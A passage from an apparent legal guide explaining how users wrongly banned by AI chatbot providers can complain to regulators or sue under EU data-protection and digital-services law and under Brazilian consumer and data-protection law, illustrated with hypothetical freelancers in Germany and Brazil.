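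Regulators point to their workload. Paul McDonagh-Forde, the DPC's attaché in Brussels, told a conference in Dublin in May that people contacted the DPC 45% more often in 2025 than in 2024, and that contacts in the first months of 2026 were 60% above the 2024 level (Law Society of Ireland, *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*). Authorities elsewhere in Europe report the same trend and largely attribute it to people using language models to write their complaints. *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* (Coin-Deleau, 2026) reported that 2025 was a record year for many of these authorities.

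The explanation is plausible, since a chatbot can turn an angry paragraph into a formal complaint in a minute. But nobody can reliably count AI-drafted complaints, and some of the contacts may be questions rather than complaints. Some of the increase could also come from people with good claims who would have given up before.

The surge also came too late to explain older delays, such as the one in the OpenAI case in 2023 and 2024. Critics blame the delays on a structure in which one country's authority handles cases from across the EU under its own national procedure. *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson, attributes "systematic failings" to this decentralised model and mentions criticism of slow complaint handling and inconsistent national standards. The regulators can fairly reply that they did not design this model, and that the law requires them to consult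 each other and hear the company before they decide against it.

Jonas can make his complaint easier to handle by keeping it to two pages with dates, the provider's replies and a numbered list of what is missing, rather than citing every article of the GDPR over twenty pages. If he uses a chatbot to draft it, he should check that any cases it cites exist.

### The new procedure from April 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) sets deadlines for cross-border complaints. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only complaints lodged after 2 April 2027. Jonas would gain nothing by waiting for it, because nobody would look at his complaint for almost a year.

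Under the new rules, a complaint needs little more than the person's contact details, information identifying the company and a description of the breach. The local authority has two weeks to reject an incomplete complaint and six weeks to send a complete one to the lead authority. According to Matheson, the lead authority has 15 months after its role is confirmed to produce a draft decision, and can take 12 more months in exceptionally complex cases. The limit for simple cases is 12 months.

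A first case about AI bans is unlikely to count as simple. The regulation in principle excludes cases that raise a general legal question or affect large numbers of people in several countries, and this one would probably do both. If the DPC confirmed its role at the end of May 2027, its draft would be due at the end of August 2028, or a year later with the extension. The other authorities would then have to consider the draft.

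An authority's actions remain valid even if it has missed a deadline, but a court deciding whether it handled a complaint properly should take missed deadlines into account, which will make it easier to sue over delay. Complainants will also not have to deal with any authority other than their local one during the case. If the decision may go against them, they will be able to see the file, except for trade secrets and other confidential material.

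The regulation also creates an early resolution procedure, which could help or hurt a banned user. An authority may close a complaint about a person's rights if it has evidence that the breach has ended, for example because the provider has sent the data. In Ireland's current procedure, the DPC helps the two sides reach an agreement, whereas here the authority itself concludes that the complaint is resolved. The person has four weeks to object. A user who has received the data but still has no explanation would need to object within that period.

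Irish law firms differ on how much will change. Arthur Cox (2025) expects the regulation to "fundamentally reshape" cross-border enforcement. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* leaves open whether the reforms will have a material impact.

### Suing the provider

Article 79 of the GDPR lets Jonas sue where he lives or where the provider has an establishment, so he can choose Hamburg. Going to court can be much faster than complaining, as it was in Mekić's case against X. A German court can also issue an interim order within weeks if the matter is urgent, though a claimant who has waited for months will struggle to show urgency.

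In Germany the losing side pays the court fees and the winner's lawyer at statutory rates, so a freelancer who sues could risk far more than a monthly subscription is worth. A complaint doesn't carry this risk. Jonas could complain first and sue later, using anything the authority obtains from the provider, but the complaint may take longer than he can wait.

To get the account back, he should add a contract claim. The Munich ruling on deactivated accounts supports such a claim, and OpenAI's European terms set out specific grounds for closure that a user can challenge. OpenAI may close an account if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user broke the rules, that the law requires closure, or that the use could cause harm. It may also close unpaid accounts after a year of inactivity. If a client's network caused a location error, he would have a good argument that the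 first ground did not apply.

Under its terms, Anthropic may close an account without notice if it believes the user has materially breached them, and it then owes no refund for a subscription. It may also end any subscription with 30 days' notice and a partial refund. A customer could therefore win the account back in court and lose it again a month later, unless the court found the clause unfair or the new termination unlawful for another reason.

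Jonas's work makes the contract claim harder. He needs his invoices to prove a serious effect under Article 22, but they also prove that he used the service for business. For business use, OpenAI's terms specify California law and the courts of San Francisco, exclude liability for lost profits, and cap liability at the greater of $100 or the last 12 months' fees. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit commercial use and exclude liability for lost business. A provider could also present the invoices as evidence of a new breach.

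These clauses restrict a GDPR claim less than a contract claim. Article 79 lets all data subjects sue in the country where they live, whether or not they are consumers, and OpenAI's liability cap applies only as far as the law permits. A freelancer is therefore better off relying mainly on the GDPR claim and adding the contract claim to it.

Jonas could win his lawsuit after his data has already been deleted. Anthropic's terms allow it to delete a user's material after closing the account. The Law Society of Ireland reports that in *WS v Commission*, the EU's General Court confirmed that the GDPR gives no right to the restoration of lawfully deleted data. This is another reason to ask the provider early on to preserve everything.

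### Damages

Article 82 of the GDPR lets a person claim compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress. The claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a causal link between the two. The company escapes liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way.

Causation will often be the hardest part. Suppose a client cancels a €4,000 job because Jonas cannot deliver. The provider may admit that software alone decided to close the account but argue that an employee would have done the same. Jonas can reply that a careful employee should have noticed the log-in from Hamburg a few minutes before the foreign one. If he proves only that the provider answered his access request late, he can recover the loss the delay caused, which is probably much less than the value of the job.

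Awards for non-material harm can be small. In *Bindl v Commission*, decided in January 2025, the General Court awarded a man €400 because a European Commission website had caused his IP address to be sent to the United States. The court accepted that his uncertainty about what had happened to his data was real damage. Someone who loses an account without learning why could make a similar argument.

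In *IP v Quirin Privatbank*, the Court of Justice held that Article 82 serves only to compensate, so how badly the company behaved does not affect the amount. A court also can't replace damages with an order not to repeat the breach. Without a documented financial loss, a claim may not be worth a lawyer's fee. A non-profit organisation such as noyb can act for a user without charging, but it will prefer cases that could help many people.

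Companies have some protection against people who make access requests in order to demand money. The Court of Justice held in *Brillen Rottler* that even a first access request can be excessive if the person is only trying to engineer an advantage. A series of requests to different companies, each followed by a demand for money, can be evidence of that. The exception is narrow and should not be a problem for Jonas, who asked one company about one ban.

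### Suing an inactive authority

If Jonas complains on 11 May 2026 and has heard nothing by 11 August, he can take the authority to court under Article 78. The authority has three months to tell him about the complaint's progress or outcome, but it does not have to decide the complaint in that time. A letter telling him that the case is with the DPC would probably be enough.

He also has to sue the right authority. If the Hamburg authority has forwarded his complaint promptly and the delay is in Dublin, he would have to sue the DPC in an Irish court, where legal costs are a serious deterrent. A successful action would oblige the authority to deal with his complaint but would not guarantee a fine. In September 2024, the Court of Justice held that an authority need not impose a fine or other corrective measure for every breach it finds.

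### Fines for automated decisions

Authorities have fined companies under the rules on automated decisions, but mostly over credit and platform work. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for refusing to explain why its software had rejected a credit card application. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 over similar rejections. Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million in 2024, partly because riders could not have a person review automated decisions.

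The Dutch fine against Uber is more than 140 times as large as those three together, so the total is a poor measure of how often authorities enforce these rules. The number of cases is a poor measure too, because some authorities do not publish all their decisions. The two German fines are the most useful to Jonas because they show that an authority, including the one in his own city, may act over a missing explanation alone.

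A fine goes to the state, so it would not compensate the user who complained. It may still help the next user, because a provider fined for vague answers has a reason to write clearer ones.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) offers a second route, which does not require the user to show a serious effect. When a hosting service, which stores information for its users, suspends an account because of the user's content, it must give a statement of reasons that includes the facts and the rule it relied on and discloses any use of automation. Online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' content available to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not leave the outcome to software alone.

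A platform user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. X's *Digital Services Act* page, for example, offers people with suspended accounts an internal appeal and the choice of any of these bodies. The bodies charge users little or nothing, but their rulings are not binding, as Match Group's *European Union Digital Services Act (DSA) Dispute Resolution Options* states for users of its dating apps.

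They also need the platform's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube by the end of August 2025. It complained that YouTube had sent it none of the disputed content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

A banned chatbot user's first difficulty in using the DSA is that a private conversation is not published to anyone. Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai but does not list them in its overview. It mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search company, which suggests that web search is one of them. In the same passage it mentions action against accounts, so a user can argue that the DSA covers at least some bans.

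These protections also depend on the reason for the ban. They apply when a company objects to information the user provided, such as an illegal image or a post that breaks the rules. Jonas lost his account because software misjudged his location, so even a social network could argue that its decision was not about his content.

### ChatGPT's classification as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to 30 September 2026. Anthropic put its EU figure "well below" the threshold for the six months to October 2025.

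The designation does not entitle a banned user to an internal complaint process or out-of-court settlement. Those rules apply to online platforms, and being very large does not make a search engine an online platform. The designation does require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights, by January 2027, and OpenAI will face independent audits. It will also have to give approved researchers access to data, which might eventually show how often it bans people by mistake.

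It is unsettled whether the strictest rules cover ChatGPT's functions other than search. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer prompts. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the lawyers Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messages. If ChatGPT is treated the same way, ordinary chats could stay outside the strictest rules, although Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the risks of those chats as part of a related system.

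*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues for wider coverage. It classifies ChatGPT as a hosting service because it stores what users type, and argues that custom GPTs, the versions of the chatbot that users build and can share, have features of an online platform. If this is right, a user banned over a conversation should at least receive a statement of reasons, and a user banned over a published GPT would also have a stronger claim to the complaint procedure. The paper concedes that scholars still disagree about how the law classifies search engines.

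OpenAI's own reports do not rule out the argument. In its report for 2024, OpenAI listed measures against shared conversations, GPTs, search results and forum posts, all of which other people can see. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI included ChatGPT itself among the services covered and told users that they may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the DSA's complaint procedure, but did not specify which ones. The accompanying data do not show how many Europeans OpenAI suspended, because the company counts warnings as suspensions.

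A user banned by OpenAI over content can therefore add a sentence to the appeal asking for a statement of reasons and a decision by qualified staff under Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA. If the company refuses, the user can complain free of charge to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, which in Germany is the Bundesnetzagentur. As under the GDPR, the national authority may then forward a complaint about an Irish company to Ireland, where the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, receives it.

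## Complaining and suing in Brazil

Suppose the provider sends Ana the evasive answer on 19 March 2026 and ignores her request for a review. Brazilian law gives her no certified dispute body like those that hear appeals from European social media users. But she may get her account back sooner than Jonas, because Brazilian judges often order a platform to restore an account if the platform cannot give a specific reason for closing it.

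She can use several routes at once, and she doesn't have to wait for the ANPD before she sues.

| Route | Cost to Ana | Time | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to the ANPD | Free | No deadline for a decision | Her case may count towards an inquiry, without a ruling on her own ban |
| Consumer bodies | Free | Ten days for the company's reply on Consumidor.gov | A reply, and sometimes the account |
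| Small-claims court | No court fees at first instance; a lawyer is optional for smaller claims | Days or weeks for an urgent order, months for a judgment | The account, if the provider gives no specific reason; damages are less certain |
| Ordinary civil court | Court fees and a lawyer, unless she qualifies for legal aid | Usually slower to reach a judgment | The same, with room for expert evidence |
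| Collective action | Free | Outside her control | An order covering many users, if prosecutors or an association take up the matter |

### A petition to the ANPD

The LGPD lets Ana petition the ANPD about her data once she can show that she complained to the provider and that it did not solve the problem in time. Her email of 4 March, the evasive answer and the unanswered request for a review should be enough to show this. The petition can briefly state that the provider did not tell her which criteria it used or review the decision, although Article 20 entitled her to ask for both.

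The ANPD may analyse petitions in groups and respond to all of them with one standard measure. Ana's petition could be one of several hundred that lead to an inquiry into the provider, without the ANPD ever deciding whether her own ban was right. Filing it is still worth an hour of her time, because the ANPD is more likely to notice a pattern if people write to it.

### Consumidor.gov and Procon

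People can also assert their LGPD rights through consumer-protection bodies. Ana can go to Procon, her state's consumer agency, which can summon a company and fine it. She can also use Consumidor.gov, a federal website where companies answer complaints, if she has a government login at the Silver or Gold level. She should first check that the provider has joined, because membership is voluntary for most companies. The company has 10 calendar days to reply, and Ana then has 20 days to rate the answer.

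The website has a poor record on lost accounts. According to Bahia Notícias' *Big techs acumulam 133 mil queixas por contas banidas*, Meta and Google drew 132,900 complaints there about lost access to accounts between 2021 and May 2026, almost half of all the complaints about technology companies. The figures come from a report that Ctrl+Z, a Brazilian digital-rights group, published on 12 November 2026. Only 11% of users said the company had solved their problem, and 22% said it had not. Phone companies have a solution rate of 89% on the same site, although that rate may be calculated differently.

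Not all of these complaints were about bans. Meta alone received 48,400 complaints about trouble after a hack or a scam, and Google pointed out that people also lose access by forgetting their passwords. But at least 39,000 Meta users reported losing professional income, which is Ana's situation.

Wrongful automated bans also seem to have become more common at Meta. Reports of automatic suspension rose from one case in nine to one in two, mainly after the Supreme Federal Court widened platforms' liability for users' content in 2025. Ctrl+Z suspects a surge in false positives. The group attributes the rise to something particular to Meta rather than the change in the law, because complaints about Google stayed level over the same period.

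### Small-claims court and an urgent order

Brazil's small-claims courts hear civil claims worth up to 40 times the monthly minimum wage, or R$64,840 in 2026. Ana doesn't need a lawyer for a claim of up to half that amount, and she pays no court fees at first instance. If either side appeals, she will need a lawyer, and if she appeals and loses, she may have to pay costs.

Ana should ask for an urgent order to reopen the account while the case continues. To get one, she has to show that her claim is probably sound and that waiting would harm her. Invoices, messages from clients and the provider's vague notice all help. The judge can add a fine, payable to her, for each day the provider disobeys.

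Courts can act quickly. Balduino (2026), in *Justiça Federal manda Meta restabelecer contas estudantis do RS*, reported on 17 October that a federal court in Porto Alegre had given Meta two days to restore the Instagram accounts of several student groups. The groups said that Meta had taken the accounts down all at once on 6 October, without warning or justification. They had their order within eleven days. An election was under way, which made the case more urgent than a dispute over a freelancer's subscription would be.

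Compensation is harder to get. In August 2026 a small-claims court in São Luís ordered Facebook to reactivate a user's Instagram profiles but refused compensation for moral damages, the Brazilian term for non-financial harm, according to Imirante's *Justiça determina que Facebook restabeleça perfis de usuário no Instagram* (2026).

Small-claims courts don't hear cases that need complex technical evidence, so the provider may argue that the case doesn't belong there because judging its classifier requires an expert. Ana can avoid much of this problem by limiting her claim to whether the provider gave her a specific reason and considered her reply, which a judge can decide by reading the emails. A claim that the software is biased or badly designed probably belongs in an ordinary court.

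### Why judges turn to consumer law and the Marco Civil

The LGPD entitles Ana to information and lets her ask for a review. It doesn't oblige the provider to keep her as a customer, so a judge who wants to order her account reopened will usually look for a stronger legal basis outside the LGPD.

The Consumer Defence Code of 1990, which small-claims judges apply every day, requires clear information about a service, voids clauses that put the consumer at an excessive disadvantage, and makes companies liable for defective services without proof of fault. It also lets consumers sue where they live, and a judge may shift the burden of proof to the company.

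The provider may object that Ana is not a consumer because she uses the service for work. But the Superior Court of Justice has long extended the Code to professionals and small businesses that are vulnerable in relation to the supplier, and a freelancer who cannot negotiate the provider's terms has a good claim to be vulnerable.

The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 framework law for the internet, adds rights specific to online services. Users are entitled to clear and complete information in their contracts, and consumer law applies to their dealings online. The law also voids clauses in standard-form contracts that do not give users the option of Brazilian courts for disputes over services provided in Brazil. This helps Ana if the terms send all disputes to California.

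It is also useful for evidence. Commercial internet services must keep their access logs for six months. These logs record when someone used the service and from which IP address. If an apparent foreign log-in on 28 February led to Ana's ban, the provider might lawfully delete the record at the end of August. She should ask the judge well before then to order the provider to produce it.

*O banimento de contas empresariais pelas big techs* (Pereira, 2026), an opinion article from August 2026, argues that the Consumer Code, the Marco Civil and constitutional rights together limit platforms' power to ban business accounts. Its summary of those limits omits the LGPD, but that law is still worth citing in Ana's case. The other laws support reinstatement, while Article 20 of the LGPD is the most precise basis for demanding the criteria behind the decision.

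### What courts have done with account bans

The best figures on these lawsuits come from IRIS, an internet research institute in Belo Horizonte. Its study *Decisões judiciais sobre o devido processo na moderação de conteúdo* (Silva, Dutra and Santarém, 2025) examined 191 rulings published between September 2022 and August 2024 on suspended accounts and removed posts. In 84.8% of them, the court ordered the platform to restore the account or content.

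The researchers chose one state court from each of Brazil's five regions and searched for rulings with the help of Jusbrasil, a legal database company. Two researchers screened each result independently, and a third settled disagreements. After removing duplicates and rulings on purely procedural points, they had 128 cases from São Paulo, 34 from Paraná, 19 from Goiás, seven from Amazonas and three from Bahia. They had first picked Pará for the north but found no relevant ruling there, which they attributed to poor access to the courts.

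Nearly all the rulings (94.8%) involved suspended accounts, and the owners used 80.1% of those accounts for work. Platforms usually lost because they had not justified their decisions, a failure the courts cited in 160 of the 191 rulings. Courts cited lack of notice 70 times and lack of a chance to respond or appeal 69 times. Only 7.9% of the rulings used the phrase "due process", and 28.3% cited no specific legal provision. The others relied on laws such as the Marco Civil, the Consumer Code and the Constitution.

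These numbers are encouraging for Ana, but they don't measure her odds of winning. Silva and colleagues at IRIS acknowledge that the sample is not representative, and it contains nothing from her state, Pernambuco. People with weak cases also sue less often. The researchers left out rulings that did not reach the merits, so the 84.8% cannot be used to estimate how often judges grant urgent orders. Google funded the project, but IRIS conducted it independently, and a platform is unlikely to have wanted a high success rate for users.

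The rulings concerned social networks, and a judge may think a private tool is easier to replace. But Ana complains of the same failure that was typical of the platforms, which was banning a user without giving a specific reason.

In these cases, the courts mostly objected to how the platforms had acted and did not necessarily find that the user had followed the rules. Silva and colleagues infer that judges might have upheld some of the bans if the platforms had followed a fair procedure. For example, *Juiz manda Meta reativar perfis de publicitário que teve redes bloqueadas* (Macia, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to reactivate an advertising professional's profiles because Meta had not proved its explanation that it was obeying a court order. Meta might have won if it had produced the order.

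The main source on the LGPD itself is an annual survey by Jusbrasil and a research centre at the Brazilian university IDP. In *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais*, Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026) collected more than 24,000 decisions from October 2024 to October 2025 and analysed 5,555 in depth. They used an AI tool, with human checks, to select rulings that cited specific articles of the LGPD and discussed them seriously.

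On Article 20, they found that courts still disagree despite the Superior Court of Justice's ruling on the 99 driver. Some judges hold that a company may not block an account without a defence or human review, and order reactivation and moral damages. These judges insist on human review even though the 2019 veto removed that requirement from the law. Other judges accept an automated block and consider moral damages only if the user proves that they asked for a review. Velloso and Souza had found a similar division in state courts before the 99 ruling.

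Ana should therefore ask in writing for a review before she sues, and attach the request to her claim. Without that request, one court might refuse her damages that another would have awarded.

Ana also can't count on a judge to presume moral damages from a breach of the LGPD. The Superior Court of Justice is divided on this in cases about leaked or improperly shared data. In August 2025, one panel presumed damage even though the data were not sensitive, but three months later another required proof of actual harm. Ana's claim will depend less on how the court resolves this if she has evidence of lost clients or of hours spent rebuilding her work.

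### The September 2026 ruling on bank accounts

A more recent ruling favours companies. Santos (2026) reported on 8 September, in *Brazil Bank Account Closure Rule Settled by the STJ*, that the Superior Court of Justice had ruled that consumer law does not prevent banks from closing current accounts unilaterally, as long as they give the customer prior notice.

An AI provider could argue that if a bank may end a customer relationship, a software company should be able to as well, since most people need a bank account more than a chatbot. The provider could also rely on the ruling if it loses. If a judge reopens Ana's account because she had no warning, the provider could send her a notice the next day and close the account again when the notice period ends.

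The requirement of prior notice helps Ana, however. The provider closed her account on 2 March without notice, so she is in a stronger position than a bank customer who had time to move their money. Her ban also differs from an ordinary termination because the provider accused her of something, keeps a record of the accusation, and may use it to refuse her a new account. A rule about ending contracts does not remove her right to know the criteria behind that accusation or to have it reviewed.

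A notice period would be an improvement for users in all but serious cases. Ana would have had time to export her conversations, finish her current job and test a competing service. The provider will object that warning a suspected fraudster weeks in advance would be absurd. That objection is reasonable for serious cases, and under the 99 ruling, platforms can already suspend dangerous users first and hear them afterwards.

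### Serving and enforcing against a foreign provider

How easily Ana can sue depends heavily on whether the provider has a company in Brazil. If it does, she can sue that company and serve the court papers at its office. The federal government did the same in a collective action over fraudulent advertisements. The Procuradoria Nacional da União de Defesa da Democracia's *Ação Civil Pública* names Meta's Brazilian subsidiary as the defendant and lists its São Paulo address and registration number. A subsidiary may argue that it only handles sales and that the American parent controls the accounts. The LGPD at least lets authorities notify a foreign company through its Brazilian branch or office, regardless of its contracts.

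If the provider has no company in Brazil, the court may have to send translated papers to the United States through official channels, which can take months. That would defeat the purpose of an urgent request, and small-claims courts are poorly equipped to send papers abroad. Ana could argue that the provider should have had a representative in Brazil. In its 2025 judgment on platforms' liability, the Supreme Federal Court held that internet services operating in Brazil must keep one, with full powers to answer to courts and authorities. An AI provider that sells subscriptions to Brazilians seems to fit that description.

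In an earlier case, ADC 51, the Supreme Federal Court reaffirmed that Brazilian authorities can request data directly from foreign providers that have a head office or representative in the country. A provider with an office in São Paulo can therefore hardly insist that a Brazilian judge ask an American court for Ana's log-in records.

Even if Ana wins an order, the provider may not obey it. Meta, which has a large Brazilian office, still failed to comply with several orders during the 2026 elections. Alves (2026) reported on 11 November, in *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões*, that the electoral court had unanimously fined the company R$7.5 million. A court can collect such a fine from a company with Brazilian bank accounts. If the company has no assets in Brazil, Ana might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. That court would be more willing to enforce an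 award of damages than a daily fine or an order to reopen an account.

Brazilian courts can also take the harsher step of blocking a service nationwide. The Supreme Federal Court did this to X in August 2024 after the company failed to name a legal representative. X appointed one, paid its fines and returned in October. A judge is unlikely to block an AI service over one freelancer's subscription, but the X case gives foreign companies a reason to respond to Brazilian courts.

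### Prosecutors, associations and the ANPD against Meta

A 1985 law on collective actions lets prosecutors, public defenders and established associations sue on behalf of many people at once. The LGPD also allows collective claims. Ana would pay nothing, but she could not decide whether or when anyone sued. Nobody appears to have brought such an action over bans by an AI provider. The campaign against Meta in October 2026 shows how such an action might develop.

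The case against Meta began with a joint complaint by the organisations Artigo 19, Conectas, Sleeping Giants Brasil and Ctrl+Z. They had gathered more than a thousand reports of blocked posts and suspended accounts during the election campaign. The complaint alleged that Meta had blocked content supporting President Lula and criticising his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, according to *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições* (Oliveira, 2026).

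On 14 October, federal prosecutors responsible for citizens' rights opened a procedure covering Meta and X. They gave the companies five days to explain whether the suspensions came from court orders or the platforms' own systems, and whether users received prior notice and a chance to defend themselves.

The ANPD opened its own procedure on 16 October. *ANPD cobra Meta por bloqueios e remoção de conteúdos* (Macia, 2026) reports that the agency acted on a submission from the prosecutors, complaints from organisations and petitions from individual citizens. The Ministry of Justice had also asked for an investigation. *Governo acionou ANPD e MPF para apurar se Meta violou leis digitais* (Marques, 2026) reports that the government wanted an audit of Meta's automated systems and a collective lawsuit.

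On Monday 19 October the ANPD gave Meta five working days to explain what criteria it used to investigate reports, remove content and block profiles, and how it stopped people from abusing its reporting tools. It also asked how Meta informed users of a suspension, how it reviewed the decision after an appeal, and which decisions it based on automated processing of personal data. The ANPD sent reports that might involve breaches of electoral law to the electoral court. Meta's deadline, counted from the day after the notice, was 26 October, the day after the presidential run-off.

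The prosecutors did not wait for it and filed a collective action in the federal courts of Rio Grande do Sul on 21 October. They wanted an injunction restoring the accounts immediately (Maia, *MPF entra com ação para Meta não barrar perfis de estudantes*, 2026). They also asked for human review of the decisions and a fine of R$500,000 per account if Meta disobeyed (Nery, *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*, 2026). The fine would apply for each day (Observador, *MP Federal pede à Justiça que obrigue Meta a restaurar contas suspensas*, 2026). Separately, the prosecutors sent Meta a list of recommendations and gave it 48 hours to say whether it would follow them (O Dia, *MPF pede a Meta medidas urgentes por moderação transparente*, 2026).

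By early December neither the ANPD nor the court appeared to have announced a result. The ANPD may be examining Meta's answers without publishing them. The electoral court's fine in November came from separate proceedings.

The ANPD asked Meta almost the same questions that Ana has for her provider. Any conclusions it publishes could be the first indication of how it applies Article 20 to closed accounts. But its speed in the Meta case is a poor guide to how it would treat her petition, because Meta's bans affected a presidential election, a thousand documented cases arrived together, and the president's government was asking for action.

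### The ANPD's powers and fines

The ANPD can fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil for the previous year, excluding taxes, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infringement. The ceiling matters only for groups that earn more than R$2.5 billion a year in Brazil. An AI provider with Brazilian revenue of R$400 million would face at most R$8 million per infringement. The ANPD can also issue warnings, publicise a breach and order a company to delete data. It can suspend the processing if it has already imposed a fine or another lesser sanction in the same case. A provider would probably worry more about having its automated bans suspended until it offered proper reviews than about the fine.

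Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, issued its first sanction in 2023 against Telekall, a small company that had offered lists of WhatsApp contacts for election advertising. Telekall had also failed to appoint a person to handle data-protection requests. The fines totaled R$14,400.

The ANPD has since become much bolder. On 25 August 2026, ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, more than 10,000 times the Telekall total. It found five violations in the handling of children's data. TikTok had no valid legal basis for processing the data, whether or not the child had an account, and had not taken effective steps to prevent such processing. ByteDance must delete the unlawfully collected data and carry out a compliance plan. It had ten working days to appeal to the ANPD's board.

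That decision rests on Articles 6 and 7 of the LGPD, which set out general principles and legal bases, and not on Article 20. The ANPD does not appear to have published any sanction for refusing to explain or review an automated decision.

### Why Article 20 has not led to sanctions

One explanation is that the ANPD has not finished its rule on automated decisions. A company can argue that it does not know how detailed its explanation must be or when a review is due. This is fair in borderline cases, but it doesn't excuse a provider that gives no criteria at all, because Article 20 already requires clear and adequate information. The ANPD also questioned Meta about automated decisions without waiting for the rule.

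The agency's newness explains more of its early record than of its recent one. It could not impose sanctions until August 2021, and it took almost two more years to issue the first. But in 2026 it fined ByteDance R$153.7 million, so it is able to act against an AI provider.

Competing priorities better explain the present situation. Brazil's 2025 digital statute for children and adolescents gave the ANPD a large new task, including a timetable for reliable age checks on online services. Few people would object to putting children first, but doing so may create more cases like Ana's, because companies under pressure to keep minors out will also lock out some adults by mistake. Complaints about moderation on Meta's networks rose sharply in April and May 2026, just after the statute took effect, although Ctrl+Z doubts that the law was the cause.

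Users' own choices probably matter as much as the missing rule. Some go to court instead of petitioning the ANPD, and many others stop at Consumidor.gov, where they complain about a lost account rather than an automated decision. The ANPD therefore receives few petitions that mention Article 20, while judges settle the disputes under consumer law. This fits the many complaints and the absence of sanctions better than the missing rule does, although the ANPD could have opened an inquiry on its own initiative at any time.
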